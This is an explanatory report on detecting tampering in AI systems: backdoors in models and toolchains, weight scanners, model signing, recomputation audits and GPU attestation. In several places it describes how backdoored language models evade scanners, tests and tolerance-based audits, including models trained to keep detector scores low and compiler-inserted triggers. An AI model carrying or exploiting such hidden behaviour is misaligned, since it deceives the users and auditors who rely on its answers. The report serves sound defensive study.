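Official guidance has begun to cover the layers beneath the model. NIST's SP 800-234, published on 4 May 2026, adapts 60 of the institute's general security controls to high-performance computing systems, including those that run AI. The G7 countries have issued guidance on bills of materials for AI, which are lists of a system's components. The guidance covers seven groups of information, including models, datasets, infrastructure and security properties. Canada's Cyber Centre advises organisations to keep such lists for their software and, where possible, their AI components, and to update them whenever a system changes. Cyber Security News' *AI Data Center Security Checklist*, which also promotes Eclypsium's products, summarises all three.

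After the LiteLLM attacks, a bill of materials would have helped companies find which of their systems had installed the bad version. It is less useful against an attack that nobody has discovered, because it can show that a server uses a certain version of cuBLAS but not whether that version calculates correctly.

These documents are mostly advisory. One measure with legal force is CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, which includes the MegaRAC BMC flaw. US federal civilian agencies must fix the flaws on that list by a deadline, but this requirement does not apply to private AI companies.

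### China's complaint about NVIDIA chips

Governments also worry that a supplier might build hidden functions into its own products. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips. It also said that American AI experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It asked NVIDIA for an explanation and supporting documents, but published no technical evidence.

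NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they contained no kill switches or spyware either. He argued that such functions would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. He also rejected a comparison with the "find my phone" feature on smartphones, because that is optional software that the owner controls.

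Both sides had interests beyond security. China wanted its companies to rely less on American chips, and NVIDIA wanted to keep selling to them. The complaint was about tracking and remote shutdown, so even if it were true, it would not mean that the H20 produced wrong results. Outsiders could not check NVIDIA's denial by reading its GPU firmware, because the source code is not public.

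## Do tests, scans and signatures of the model catch such tampering?

Few companies can inspect NVIDIA's firmware or rebuild its libraries, but many already check the models they use. They ask the model test questions, scan it for malware or backdoors, and verify that the file is the one its developer published. These checks take little effort compared with auditing a toolchain. How much the checks can find depends on where the attacker made the change.

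### How many tests it takes

Suppose that an alteration changes the answers to a fraction f of ordinary inputs, and that a tester draws n inputs at random. Each input misses the alteration with probability 1 − f, so the chance that at least one hits it is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If the alteration affects one input in a million, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of including an affected input, and three million have about a 95% chance. In general, if the alteration affects a fraction f of inputs, a tester needs about 3/f inputs for a 95% chance.

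The formula holds only if the tester recognises every altered answer. If nine out of ten altered answers look normal, the chance of detecting the tampering with three million tests drops to about 26%. Anthropic's evaluations had this problem with the accidental compiler fault, because Claude often recovered from a wrong token. The tests also have to run on the software that serves customers, because an evaluation server with an untampered compiler would answer correctly even if a test question contained the trigger.

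Testing is much less likely to expose a backdoor with a carefully chosen trigger, because f is then the share of ordinary inputs that contain the trigger. An attacker can make that share almost zero, as with ImpNet's image trigger.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no practical test can detect certain backdoors. In their hypothetical example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier is as accurate as promised on applications the bank kept back for testing. But the company has kept a secret key, which it can use to get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

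"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" first shows how to add a hidden backdoor to any classifier. The altered classifier behaves differently only when an input carries a valid digital signature, which nobody can produce without the secret key. Testers who can only submit inputs and read the answers have no feasible way to find an input on which the original and altered classifiers differ, even if they can query both. The proof assumes that digital signatures can't be forged, as much of internet security does. It doesn't cover testers who examine the network itself, where the signature check might be visible.

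The second result covers that case, but only for two simple kinds of model, both with a single hidden layer built from random features. The company follows the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The bank may still be unable to tell whether the model has a backdoor, even if it sees the weights, the architecture and the training data. The proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve a certain problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, or find a tightly connected group hidden in a random network.

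Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out a weakness in the lattice-based construction: people without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even better than the backdoor does. Their own construction works for deeper networks, and even a defender with unlimited computing power could detect the backdoor only slightly better than by guessing. But the first layer must be a fixed random matrix, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. The backdoor is also more limited, letting its owner find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same. None of these white-box proofs covers an ordinary large language model.

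*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) offers a more encouraging result about attackers who can only attach false labels to training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn to recognise it by running the same training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the rule for the trigger was easy to learn, and both failed when it was cryptographically hard.

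The defender first needs examples of the trigger, and getting them may be the hardest part. Kaneko also excludes attackers who write to the weights directly or control the randomness of training. The result is therefore much less reassuring about a tampered toolchain than about poisoned data, because software below the training code can reach both the weights and the randomness.

### What scanners examine

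Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's code from tampering with its weights. An attacker can hide malicious code in a model file to run as soon as somebody loads the file. Malware scanners look for such code, while backdoor scanners look for hidden behaviour that the model has learned.

Some backdoor scanners never run the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compares a fine-tuned model's weights W with the weights W_ref of the trusted model it came from. The difference is

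ΔW = W − W_ref.

The scanner gives every token a score s for how strongly ΔW acts on it. It then compares that score with the same token's scores in several clean fine-tuned models:

z = (s − μ) / σ,

where μ is their average and σ their standard deviation. This second step is essential, because any fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens. In one test, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the scanner ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

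The scanner found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, in two language models with fewer than 400 million parameters each. It missed all eight models that Khilar had trained to keep the scanner's score low, although their backdoors still worked every time. An attacker who knows how the scanner works can therefore avoid it with little loss to the backdoor.

Large models are harder to scan. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a multi-year programme on backdoor detection by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Scanning weights was fast and worked best on small models when clean models were available for comparison, but it was much less effective on large, complex models. Running the model to search for the backdoor's trigger was more successful but took far more computing.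 The report describes large language models as an unsolved security challenge.

Microsoft's scanner runs the model and prompts it to repeat memorised training text, because models tend to memorise the examples that taught them a backdoor. The scanner then looks for phrases that capture an unusual share of the model's attention or make its output unusually predictable. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and Khilar reports that it found 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

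*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether backdoored models leak their training examples, using a model whose trigger was a tone of obsession with a fictional franchise rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a question was related to the backdoor. This result comes from a single model, but it suggests that the scanner could have trouble with triggers that depend on meaning or style.

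### Why a scanner can miss another layer

A scanner that reads only the weights can't find a change in a kernel or compiler that leaves the weights unchanged. Inspecting the architecture in the model file also misses ImpNet, which adds its trigger check later, during compilation.

A scanner that runs the model might detect the tampering only if it uses the same altered software as the customers' servers. Even then, it may miss the backdoor. Microsoft's scanner, for example, searches for memorised training examples, and a backdoor that a compiler inserts after training has none. The detectors Chen and colleagues used also failed to flag models whose backdoors became active only after compilation.

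Scanners are more useful against tampering during training, because the effects end up in the weights. But the backdoors in these studies came from ordinary training on poisoned examples. An altered kernel might leave different traces in the weights, so the scanners' published success rates may not apply.

### How model signing works

A digital signature lets a user check whether a file is the one its publisher signed. The check depends on a cryptographic hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a short string of bits called a digest. Changing one weight produces a different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest.

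The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025, as Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the signature format, which followed in June. It works like this:

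1. The publisher computes a digest of every file in the model, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
2. The publisher lists the files and their digests in a manifest.
3. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key and stores the signature in a separate file.
4. The user checks the signature with the matching public key and decides whether to trust the signer.
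5. The user's computer hashes the downloaded files again and compares the digests with the manifest. If one differs, verification fails.

Anyone who steals a publisher's private key can sign any model as that publisher. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes an alternative to a permanent key, in which the publisher obtains a certificate that is valid only long enough to sign one model and is tied to the identity of the developer or training system. A log records each signature, so a company can notice if an insider has signed a model in its name without permission.

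NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Users can verify the signatures with a public certificate and free software. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, that signs models automatically on upload.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, says a signature guarantees that nobody has tampered with the files between signing and verification. Users then don't have to trust the website that distributes the model. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, anyone with a signed model could have checked it without relying on the company's investigation.

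An insider could also change a model between training and publication, before it is signed. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible and verifying again just before the server loads the model.

### What it costs to check a large model

Verifying a signature takes very little time, but hashing a large file can be slow because the usual method processes the file in order, with each step waiting for the one before. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that a processor took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters.

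Their system, Sentry, does this work on the GPU. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes them in parallel, then hashes the digests in pairs until only one remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. With four blocks, the final digest is

H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄)),

where h₁ to h₄ are the digests of the blocks and H is the hash function. A change in any block changes the final digest.

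The fastest version was between 11 and 269 times as fast as hashing on the CPU, depending on the model and hash function. The gain was smaller with SHA-256, partly because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. Signing took about 9 milliseconds. For GPT2-XL, which occupied 8.6 gigabytes, the fastest version needed 54 megabytes of extra GPU memory. A simpler version that first copied the weights into one continuous block needed another 8.6 gigabytes.

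Sentry's published timings stop at 8.6 gigabytes, and today's largest models are much bigger. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, from Intel Labs, gives less detailed timings but covers larger sizes. It estimates that hashing 100 gigabytes on a main processor can take several minutes, and reports that its GPU method reduces this to seconds. That is plausible, because a connection running at the 32 gigabytes per second that the paper cites would deliver 100 gigabytes in about three seconds. If a model doesn't fit in GPU memory, the method hashes it in pieces.

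At these speeds, a company could check a model every time it loads. The work grows with the number of versions the company keeps, because each fine-tuned or compressed copy has different weights and needs its own signature.

### What a valid signature leaves open

The manifest lists the model's files, not the compiler, numerical libraries, drivers or firmware that will use them. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* notes that current methods verify the model but not the complete environment in which it runs. Sharif writes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that a signature on a stored file does not cover the answers the model produces. Other signatures may cover the libraries, but SolarWinds and the October LiteLLM attack showed that a supplier can sign malicious software without knowing it. In the same way, a developer could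 sign weights that an altered kernel had changed during training.

When the main processor hashes the weights file and then copies the weights to the GPU, an attacker with access to the connection or to GPU memory could change them during the copy. Hashing the copy on the GPU detects this, but misses changes made later, as in the Eclypsium study. A company could repeat the hash at intervals to find those changes, as long as the altered weights were still in memory.

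Sentry's threat model covers only tampering before the weights reach GPU memory, and it assumes that the user's system is secure. Sentry computes its hashes with GPU kernels, which depend on NVIDIA's compiler and driver. If an intruder controlled those layers, the resulting digest would no longer be reliable. Attestation, in which hardware reports what software it has loaded, is meant to provide evidence about those layers.

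### Why the checks are still worth running

An attacker who replaces a model file may need only a stolen account at a hosting site or access to a storage server. Changing the loaded weights or the GPU software takes much deeper access. Signatures block file replacement and take seconds per model, and malware scanners can find harmful code before anyone loads the file. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the signing standard and sells model scanning, advises using both because a publisher can sign a model that already contains malicious code.

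Ordinary tests can still catch crude sabotage, and signed files help engineers locate a fault once it appears. If a model starts giving strange answers but its files still match the manifest, engineers can rule out damage to the stored copy and check the software, the hardware and the weights in memory.

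## Can a training run or an answer be recomputed and checked?

A signature can confirm that a server loaded the right weights, but not that its compiler, libraries and GPU kernels used them correctly. An auditor could check the calculation by repeating it. The company running the model would keep a customer's prompt and the model's answer, and the auditor, with a copy of the weights, would run the model on the same prompt and compare the answers. The auditor could also repeat a training run and compare the final weights.

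To recompute an answer, the auditor needs the prompt, the weights and the seed, which is the number the software uses to generate its random choices of tokens. To interpret a mismatch, the auditor must either reproduce the rounding exactly or know how large a difference can arise without tampering.

Checking an answer is faster than producing it. A model writes one token at a time, but an auditor who already has the text can pass all of it through the model at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this is often three to five times as fast per token as generating the text. Training has no such shortcut, so a full check of a training run takes at least as much computation as the original run.

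### Identical bits on the same kind of machine

The order in which a kernel adds numbers depends on the batch size. When a GPU has few requests, a kernel may split one long sum among several processor units to keep them all busy, then add the partial results. With many requests, each unit can compute a whole sum.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order for every batch size. For matrix multiplication, the developers used one kernel configuration throughout. For attention, they fixed the size of each piece of the sum instead of the number of pieces. A sum over 1,000 earlier tokens is always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whereas an ordinary kernel might use four pieces of 250 and a different number later.

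With ordinary kernels, Qwen3-235B produced 80 different answers in 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". All 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The batch-invariant kernels were slower. On one GPU with an 8-billion-parameter model, the serving program vLLM took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with its default kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention. Results also stay identical only if the hardware and software stay the same.

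Other developers quickly took up the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced support in SGLang, another popular serving program, the same month. By January 2026 vLLM had adopted it too, according to *LLM-42* (2026). That paper proposes an alternative with less overhead, which generates text with fast kernels, checks it with fixed-order ones, and goes back whenever a token differs. According to Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels for its V4 models and reported a negligible slowdown in generating text. Most servers still don't run this way, because many uses of a chatbot don't need identical answers.

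Cankaya shows that an auditor doesn't need special kernels if the company records the batch size at each step. Unmodified vLLM returned identical bits on repeated runs as long as the GPU type, software versions, number format, batch size and division of the model among GPUs stayed the same. Two A100 cards from different cloud companies also gave matching results. The exceptions were certain kernels for models with compressed integer weights. In these kernels, processor units add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, so the result can change from run to run.

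Exact comparison reveals small changes. When Cankaya moved from version 11.8 of NVIDIA's CUDA software to version 12.1, the model's internal values changed by 1% to 5%. An altered kernel would also cause a mismatch if it changed even one bit of the values the auditor compares.

### Identical bits on different machines

An auditor may not own the same GPUs as the company it is auditing. Gensyn, a company that wants to let strangers rent each other computing power for AI, has written a library called RepOps, which replaces common operations with versions that give the same bits on different hardware (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025, *Verde*).

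In a matrix product, only the additions within each entry need a fixed order. RepOps therefore calculates many entries in parallel but adds each entry's terms one after another. The table shows how much longer this took than ordinary PyTorch.

| Model | NVIDIA GPU | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | A100, 40 GB | +84% | +312% |
| Llama-1B | T4, 16 GB | +218% | +374% |
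| Llama-1B | A100, 40 GB | +58% | +67% |
| Llama-8B | A100, 80 GB | +98% | +126% (fine-tuning) |

Both sides of the comparison used FP32, the only format RepOps supported. Large models usually run in shorter, faster formats, so switching to RepOps would slow them down more than the comparison showed. RepOps also worked only on a single GPU, while the largest training runs use thousands.

Cankaya instead left the GPU's software unchanged and predicted its rounding with a program that runs entirely on CPUs. The program imitates the fixed order in which NVIDIA's Tensor Cores add numbers, the further ordering set by each kernel, and the GPU's approximations of functions such as exponentials. For one of those functions, Cankaya recorded the GPU's output for every possible 32-bit input in a 4-gigabyte table.

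The program predicted the feed-forward layers of Qwen3-4B with no wrong bits on four types of NVIDIA GPU. In the more complicated attention layers, it matched all 71 million values tested on a 4,000-token text. It doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or training. *Hawkeye* (2026) also aims to reproduce the arithmetic of Tensor Cores so that an auditor can repeat a provider's work.

### Settling a dispute about a training run

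*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) presents a procedure for finding out who made the error when an auditor repeats a long training run and gets different weights. The procedure is "optimistic" because the client accepts the model unless an auditor challenges it.

The trainer and the auditor may have different GPUs, which can add numbers in different orders, so both calculate in FP64, a 64-bit format, and round to FP32, a 32-bit format, after each layer. The order of addition usually affects only the last FP64 digits, which the rounding removes. The two can still round differently when a result lies almost halfway between two FP32 values. For example, in decimal, if the trainer gets 0.12500001 and the auditor gets 0.12499999, rounding to two places gives 0.13 and 0.12. The trainer therefore logs how it rounded the close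 cases, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

The procedure has five steps:

1. The trainer trains the model, saves the rounding log, and records a digest of the weights at regular intervals in a Merkle tree.
2. The auditor repeats the training with the same data, random numbers and rounding log, and builds a second tree.
3. They compare the final digests of the two trees. If these match, the model passes.
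4. If they differ, the two parties work down the trees to find the first interval after which their weights disagree. Each comparison halves the search, so 1,000 intervals need about ten comparisons.
5. A judge repeats only that interval and decides who was wrong.

Srivastava and colleagues obtained identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU when they trained an image classifier with 23 million parameters and when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. Training took 20% to 40% longer for the trainer and 30% to 70% longer for the auditor. The GPT-2 log took up about 20 megabytes per training step, or 200 gigabytes for 10,000 steps, although the auditor used only about 20 log entries per step.

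A dishonest trainer could try to steer the model by choosing how to round the close cases. There are few such cases, and each choice changes a value only slightly, so Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer could not plant a chosen backdoor this way. They leave open what else the trainer might achieve.

Verde narrows a dispute further, to a single operation. The client gives the same job to two or more computing companies. If their results differ, a referee finds the first training step on which they disagree, and then the first operation in that step on which they disagree, such as one matrix multiplication. The referee repeats only that operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The companies have to repeat some of their work to locate the step, but less than 6% if they saved 20 evenly spaced checkpoints.

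The client can rely on the result if at least one company is honest. According to Arun and colleagues, paying two companies and using RepOps costs less than ten times as much as ordinary training. Nobody has published such a check of a leading company's full training run, and the largest published tests of these two methods are several orders of magnitude smaller.

### Comparing within a tolerance

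An auditor who can't reproduce every bit can accept small differences. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) does this by comparing a model's activations. At every 32nd token, the provider records the 128 largest activations from the last layer, because rounding disturbs large values less than small ones. A compact encoding reduces each record to 258 bytes.

The auditor recalculates these values and compares them with the record. In BF16, a record passes if at most 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the remaining digits differ only slightly on average. Honest runs on different GPUs and with different attention kernels produced at most 28 mismatched exponents. Adding a hidden instruction to the prompt produced at least 67, and substituting another model produced at least 125. The test classified all of these cases correctly.

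*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that trained a reasoning model on computers whose owners did not know each other. The computers generated answers for reinforcement learning, and the project used TOPLOC to check randomly chosen batches. It rewarded owners for valid work and penalized them for invalid work, and they did not know which batches it would check.

TOPLOC confirms that the model could have processed a text, but not that the model generated it. A dishonest provider could write any answer, pass it through the correct model, and submit the resulting activations. Karvonen and colleagues address this with Token-DiFR, which checks the words themselves.

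Many serving programs choose a token by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total. If ℓ_i is the score of token i, T the temperature and g_i the noise, the total is

s_i = ℓ_i + T·g_i.

The auditor uses the same seed and therefore gets the same noise. If the provider reports token c, the auditor calculates

δ = (the highest s_i) − s_c.

δ is the total for the auditor's best token minus the total for the reported token, so it is 0 when the two tokens are the same. If the best token has a total of 5.60 and the reported one 5.55, δ is 0.05, which rounding could explain. If the reported token has a total of 1, δ is 4.6, which rounding could hardly explain. The auditor caps very large values of δ, averages δ over many tokens, and compares the average with results from honest machines.

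With a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues then altered the software in several ways and measured how many tokens they needed to tell the altered version from an unaltered one, with a 1% false alarm rate.

| Alteration | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Compressing the weights to 4 bits | About 300 |
| Using the wrong seed | 100–500 |
| Storing attention data in 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 |
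| Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 | A few thousand |

The last row is less reliable than it looks. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard score could not detect the temperature change when the honest runs came from two types of GPU, because the normal differences were too large. It also missed a simulated bug that replaced 1% of tokens with a random pick from the two most likely. A score that gave more weight to rare, large errors detected both.

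A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations. It detected 4-bit weights from only two tokens. In the hardest test, with answers generated on an A100 and checked on an H200, it needed 7.25 bytes per token to detect the 8-bit attention data, while TOPLOC needed 32. Like TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR doesn't check how the software chose the words, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using it with Token-DiFR for critical applications.

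Newer methods are designed to audit companies that keep their weights secret. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way for clients to recompute selected blocks of a fine-tuning run or an answer inside a protected area of the hardware. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the auditor sends requests that look like any other user's, then asks the company to prove how far its answers were from those of the promised model. Over many requests, the auditor can use the pattern of distances to distinguish ordinary rounding from a substituted model.

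### What a tolerance leaves room for

Most of these methods are designed to catch a provider who saves money by running a cheaper model. That changes nearly every calculation, so the evidence accumulates quickly. A saboteur can run the full model and change only a few words. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to a prompt or slight further training are much harder for TOPLOC to detect. Token-DiFR would detect a very unlikely word, but when two words have nearly equal scores, an attacker could choose either one without being detected.

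*Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured this freedom in a related setting, a search system that stores each text as a list of numbers. If an audit accepted any list close enough to the recalculated one, a dishonest publisher could hijack between 2% and 100% of searches, depending on the system. For systems that store the numbers in a coarse, compressed form, the paper proposes that the auditor recalculate and compare the compressed codes, because compression removes most rounding differences. With a properly chosen margin for borderline cases, the publisher could then hijack at most 0.16% of searches.

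### Proofs instead of recomputation

A cryptographic proof lets a company show that it calculated an answer correctly without anyone repeating the whole calculation. Early in 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one inference with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The paper's own method takes milliseconds but relies on weaker assumptions.

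Proofs have since become much cheaper to produce. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a proof of a 4,096-token calculation by the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which took 92.5 seconds to produce on one GPU and cost 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. One processor core could check it in 19 seconds. Producing a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

Proofs like this need exact arithmetic, so Sable replaces the model with a version that uses only integers. The integer version of Qwen2.5 had the same most likely token as the BF16 model at 86.3% of positions. Two newer Qwen models lost less than 2 percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The company would have to serve the integer version to its customers, because the proof covers only that version.

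Sable also reveals information about the weights. About 20,000 proofs are enough to reconstruct them, so it suits only models whose weights are already public. Anthropic's FlashProve keeps the weights secret, and Solberg describes its use on a model with 400 billion parameters. By default, however, each FlashProve proof covers only one token.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) offers proofs for ordinary floating-point models by checking randomly chosen parts of the calculation within a tolerance. At the default settings, a provider could replace almost half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% means a proof needs about 6.6 times the resources. Song acknowledges that the method does not protect against small changes to an answer by a provider who has run the full model, and a single changed word can reverse a medical or legal recommendation.

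### An auditor with the same altered software

A more basic weakness of recomputation is that the check passes if the company and the auditor use the same altered compiler, library or firmware, because both get the same wrong answer. Better reproducibility doesn't help; it only makes the two wrong answers match more closely.

Recomputing a result with the same software can repeat the original error, even when the error is accidental. An auditor who repeated Qiu and Yao's failed training run with the same flash-attention kernel would have got the same damaged weights and confirmed them. An auditor who compiled Chen and colleagues' malicious model with the same compiler for the same GPU would also reproduce the backdoor's answers.

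Verde has the same problem, because if two companies use the same altered driver, their results agree and no dispute reaches the referee. Arun and colleagues advise choosing companies that are unlikely to suffer related faults, and name a shared data centre as one possible source of these. A shared supplier of compilers and drivers would be another, and is harder to avoid.

An auditor can guard against tampering by recomputing with an independent implementation, just as diverse double-compiling uses a second compiler. If the auditor's software and hardware come from different suppliers than the original system's, an attacker has to alter both systems so that they fail in the same way. But independent software adds numbers in a different order, which brings back rounding differences, so the results can no longer be compared exactly.

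Karvonen and colleagues compared vLLM with Hugging Face's separate implementation of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The differences between these two legitimate programs were about as large as those caused by storing attention data in 8 bits. Accepting both programs as normal would have hidden the switch to 8-bit storage, which the researchers wanted to detect, so they left the Hugging Face runs out of their main results.

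Cankaya's program comes closest to avoiding this trade-off, since it runs on a different kind of processor and still predicts the GPU's exact bits. If a kernel had a hidden trigger and the auditor checked a calculation containing it, the kernel's output would differ from the program's prediction. However, the program is not completely independent of the GPU. Its tables for the GPU's special functions come from Cankaya's measurements of real NVIDIA chips, so they would copy any tampering in those functions.

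Gensyn has also shown that RepOps gives the same results on a CPU and a GPU for certain Llama models, so one side of a comparison could run without NVIDIA's compiler and driver. A proof is another way to avoid the problem, because altered software on the company's machines should not be able to produce a valid proof of a wrong answer. The auditor then has to trust only the program that checks the proof.

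None of these checks of answers can reveal tampering during training. If an altered kernel has already changed the weights, an honest auditor who uses those weights will get the same answers as the company. Only repeating the training independently could expose the change, and for a large model that is by far the most expensive check.

### Spot checks and rare triggers

Auditors would normally check a random sample. Cankaya calculates that checking 3,200 randomly chosen requests would give a 96% chance of catching a company that misreports one in every 1,000. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, rerunning that many in a day would take about three server processors, or at least 30 if they also had to imitate a GPU.

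If a backdoor activates in one answer per million, the same 3,200 checks would have only about a 0.3% chance of including an affected answer. Even if they included one, methods that average over thousands of tokens could dilute the evidence from a single short answer.

Checking every request would be expensive. Cankaya cites average requests of about 5,400 tokens with answers of 600. An auditor can check an answer faster than the model wrote it, but this saves little because the auditor also has to process the long prompt again. If a model reads tokens three to five times as fast as it writes them, checking every request would add roughly 70% to 80% to the computing bill.

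A company could instead keep the records needed to repeat any answer and check the most important answers, such as those that informed a medical decision or led to a customer's complaint. The auditor would not have to guess the attacker's trigger, as someone testing the model in advance would, because it would already be in the saved prompt. But the company would have to store its customers' prompts, and someone would have to suspect an answer before its records were deleted.

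## What does hardware attestation prove about the software underneath?

Recomputing an answer won't expose an altered driver if the company and its auditor both use that driver. With attestation, the hardware instead records which firmware and software it has loaded and signs the record, so someone elsewhere can compare it with a list of approved versions. This takes little compute because it repeats none of the model's calculations. It can confirm that a machine runs an approved version, but not that the version calculates correctly.

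### From a key in the chip to a signed report

The manufacturer builds two things into the chip that nobody should be able to change later: a secret key, unique to that chip, and the first code it runs. *πCreds* (2026) summarises the principle: the chip uses this key to sign its output together with a measurement of the loaded code. A measurement is a digest, the same kind of short string that model signing uses. A typical chain works like this:

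1. The fixed code computes a digest of the next piece of firmware before running it.
2. The chip adds this measurement to a register that software can extend but not overwrite.
3. The firmware starts, measures the next stage and hands over to it. This continues up to the operating system.
4. A remote user, called the verifier, sends a random number, called a nonce.
5. The chip signs the measurements and the nonce. A series of certificates links the signing key to the manufacturer.
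6. The verifier checks the signature, the nonce and the certificates, then compares the measurements with reference values, the known-good measurements.

The nonce stops an attacker from presenting an old report. The register keeps later software from hiding what ran before it. If the register holds R and the next stage has measurement m, the new value is

R_new = H(R, m),

where H is the hash function. After three stages, the register holds H(H(H(0, m₁), m₂), m₃). If somebody alters the second stage, m₂ changes and so does the final value. Nobody knows a practical way for later code to bring back the expected value. But each stage measures its successor, so a flaw in an early stage can make every later measurement unreliable.

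Many chips also check firmware signatures through secure boot. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains that NVIDIA's GPUs need attestation as well, because secure boot would accept old firmware that NVIDIA signed and later found to be faulty. An attestation report identifies the firmware version and the security settings, so a customer can reject a machine with faulty firmware or unsafe settings.

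### What an NVIDIA GPU reports

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 study from IBM and Ohio State University, Gu, Valdez and colleagues traced the attestation process on an H100. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each chip. A small security processor starts first and checks the signature on the GPU System Processor's firmware. The GPU combines its built-in secret with firmware measurements to derive a second key for signing reports, so different firmware produces a different key.

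The report contains 64 records, each with room for the digest of one component or setting, and a block of data that identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the GPU's own start-up firmware. The verifier uses these version numbers to download two reference files from NVIDIA. If the report lists driver 550.90.07, for example, the verifier needs the file for that release. It checks NVIDIA's signature on both files, asks NVIDIA whether any certificate has been revoked, and compares the measurements. The GPU passes if

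mᵢ ∈ Gᵢ for every record i that the files cover,

where mᵢ is the reported measurement and Gᵢ is the set of values NVIDIA allows. One mismatch is enough to fail.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the individual results, which include whether the nonce matched, whether secure boot was on, and whether the GPU's debugging functions were enabled. A pass means a genuine NVIDIA GPU has just reported firmware that NVIDIA lists as good for those versions.

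CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) found that passing the check against the "driver reference file" does not verify the driver, despite the file's name. The GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses (settings burned into the chip) and the firmware that the driver sends it, but not the part of the driver that runs in the operating-system kernel on the CPU. A malicious driver could load genuine firmware, get a clean GPU report, and then interfere with the encrypted connection to the GPU. To rule this out, the customer has to check the driver from the CPU side.

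NVIDIA makes the chip, writes and signs its firmware, certifies its key and issues the reference values. It also runs an online service that compares the chip's measurements with those values and reports the result. Customers can run the comparison themselves, but they still rely on NVIDIA for both the measurements and the reference values.

### Trusted execution environments on the CPU and GPU

A signed report doesn't stop anyone from changing the memory afterwards. A trusted execution environment addresses this by shielding the code and data in one area of the machine from everything else. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes it as a separation of roles, in which a cloud provider runs the chip, the chip's maker secures it, and the customer controls the data.

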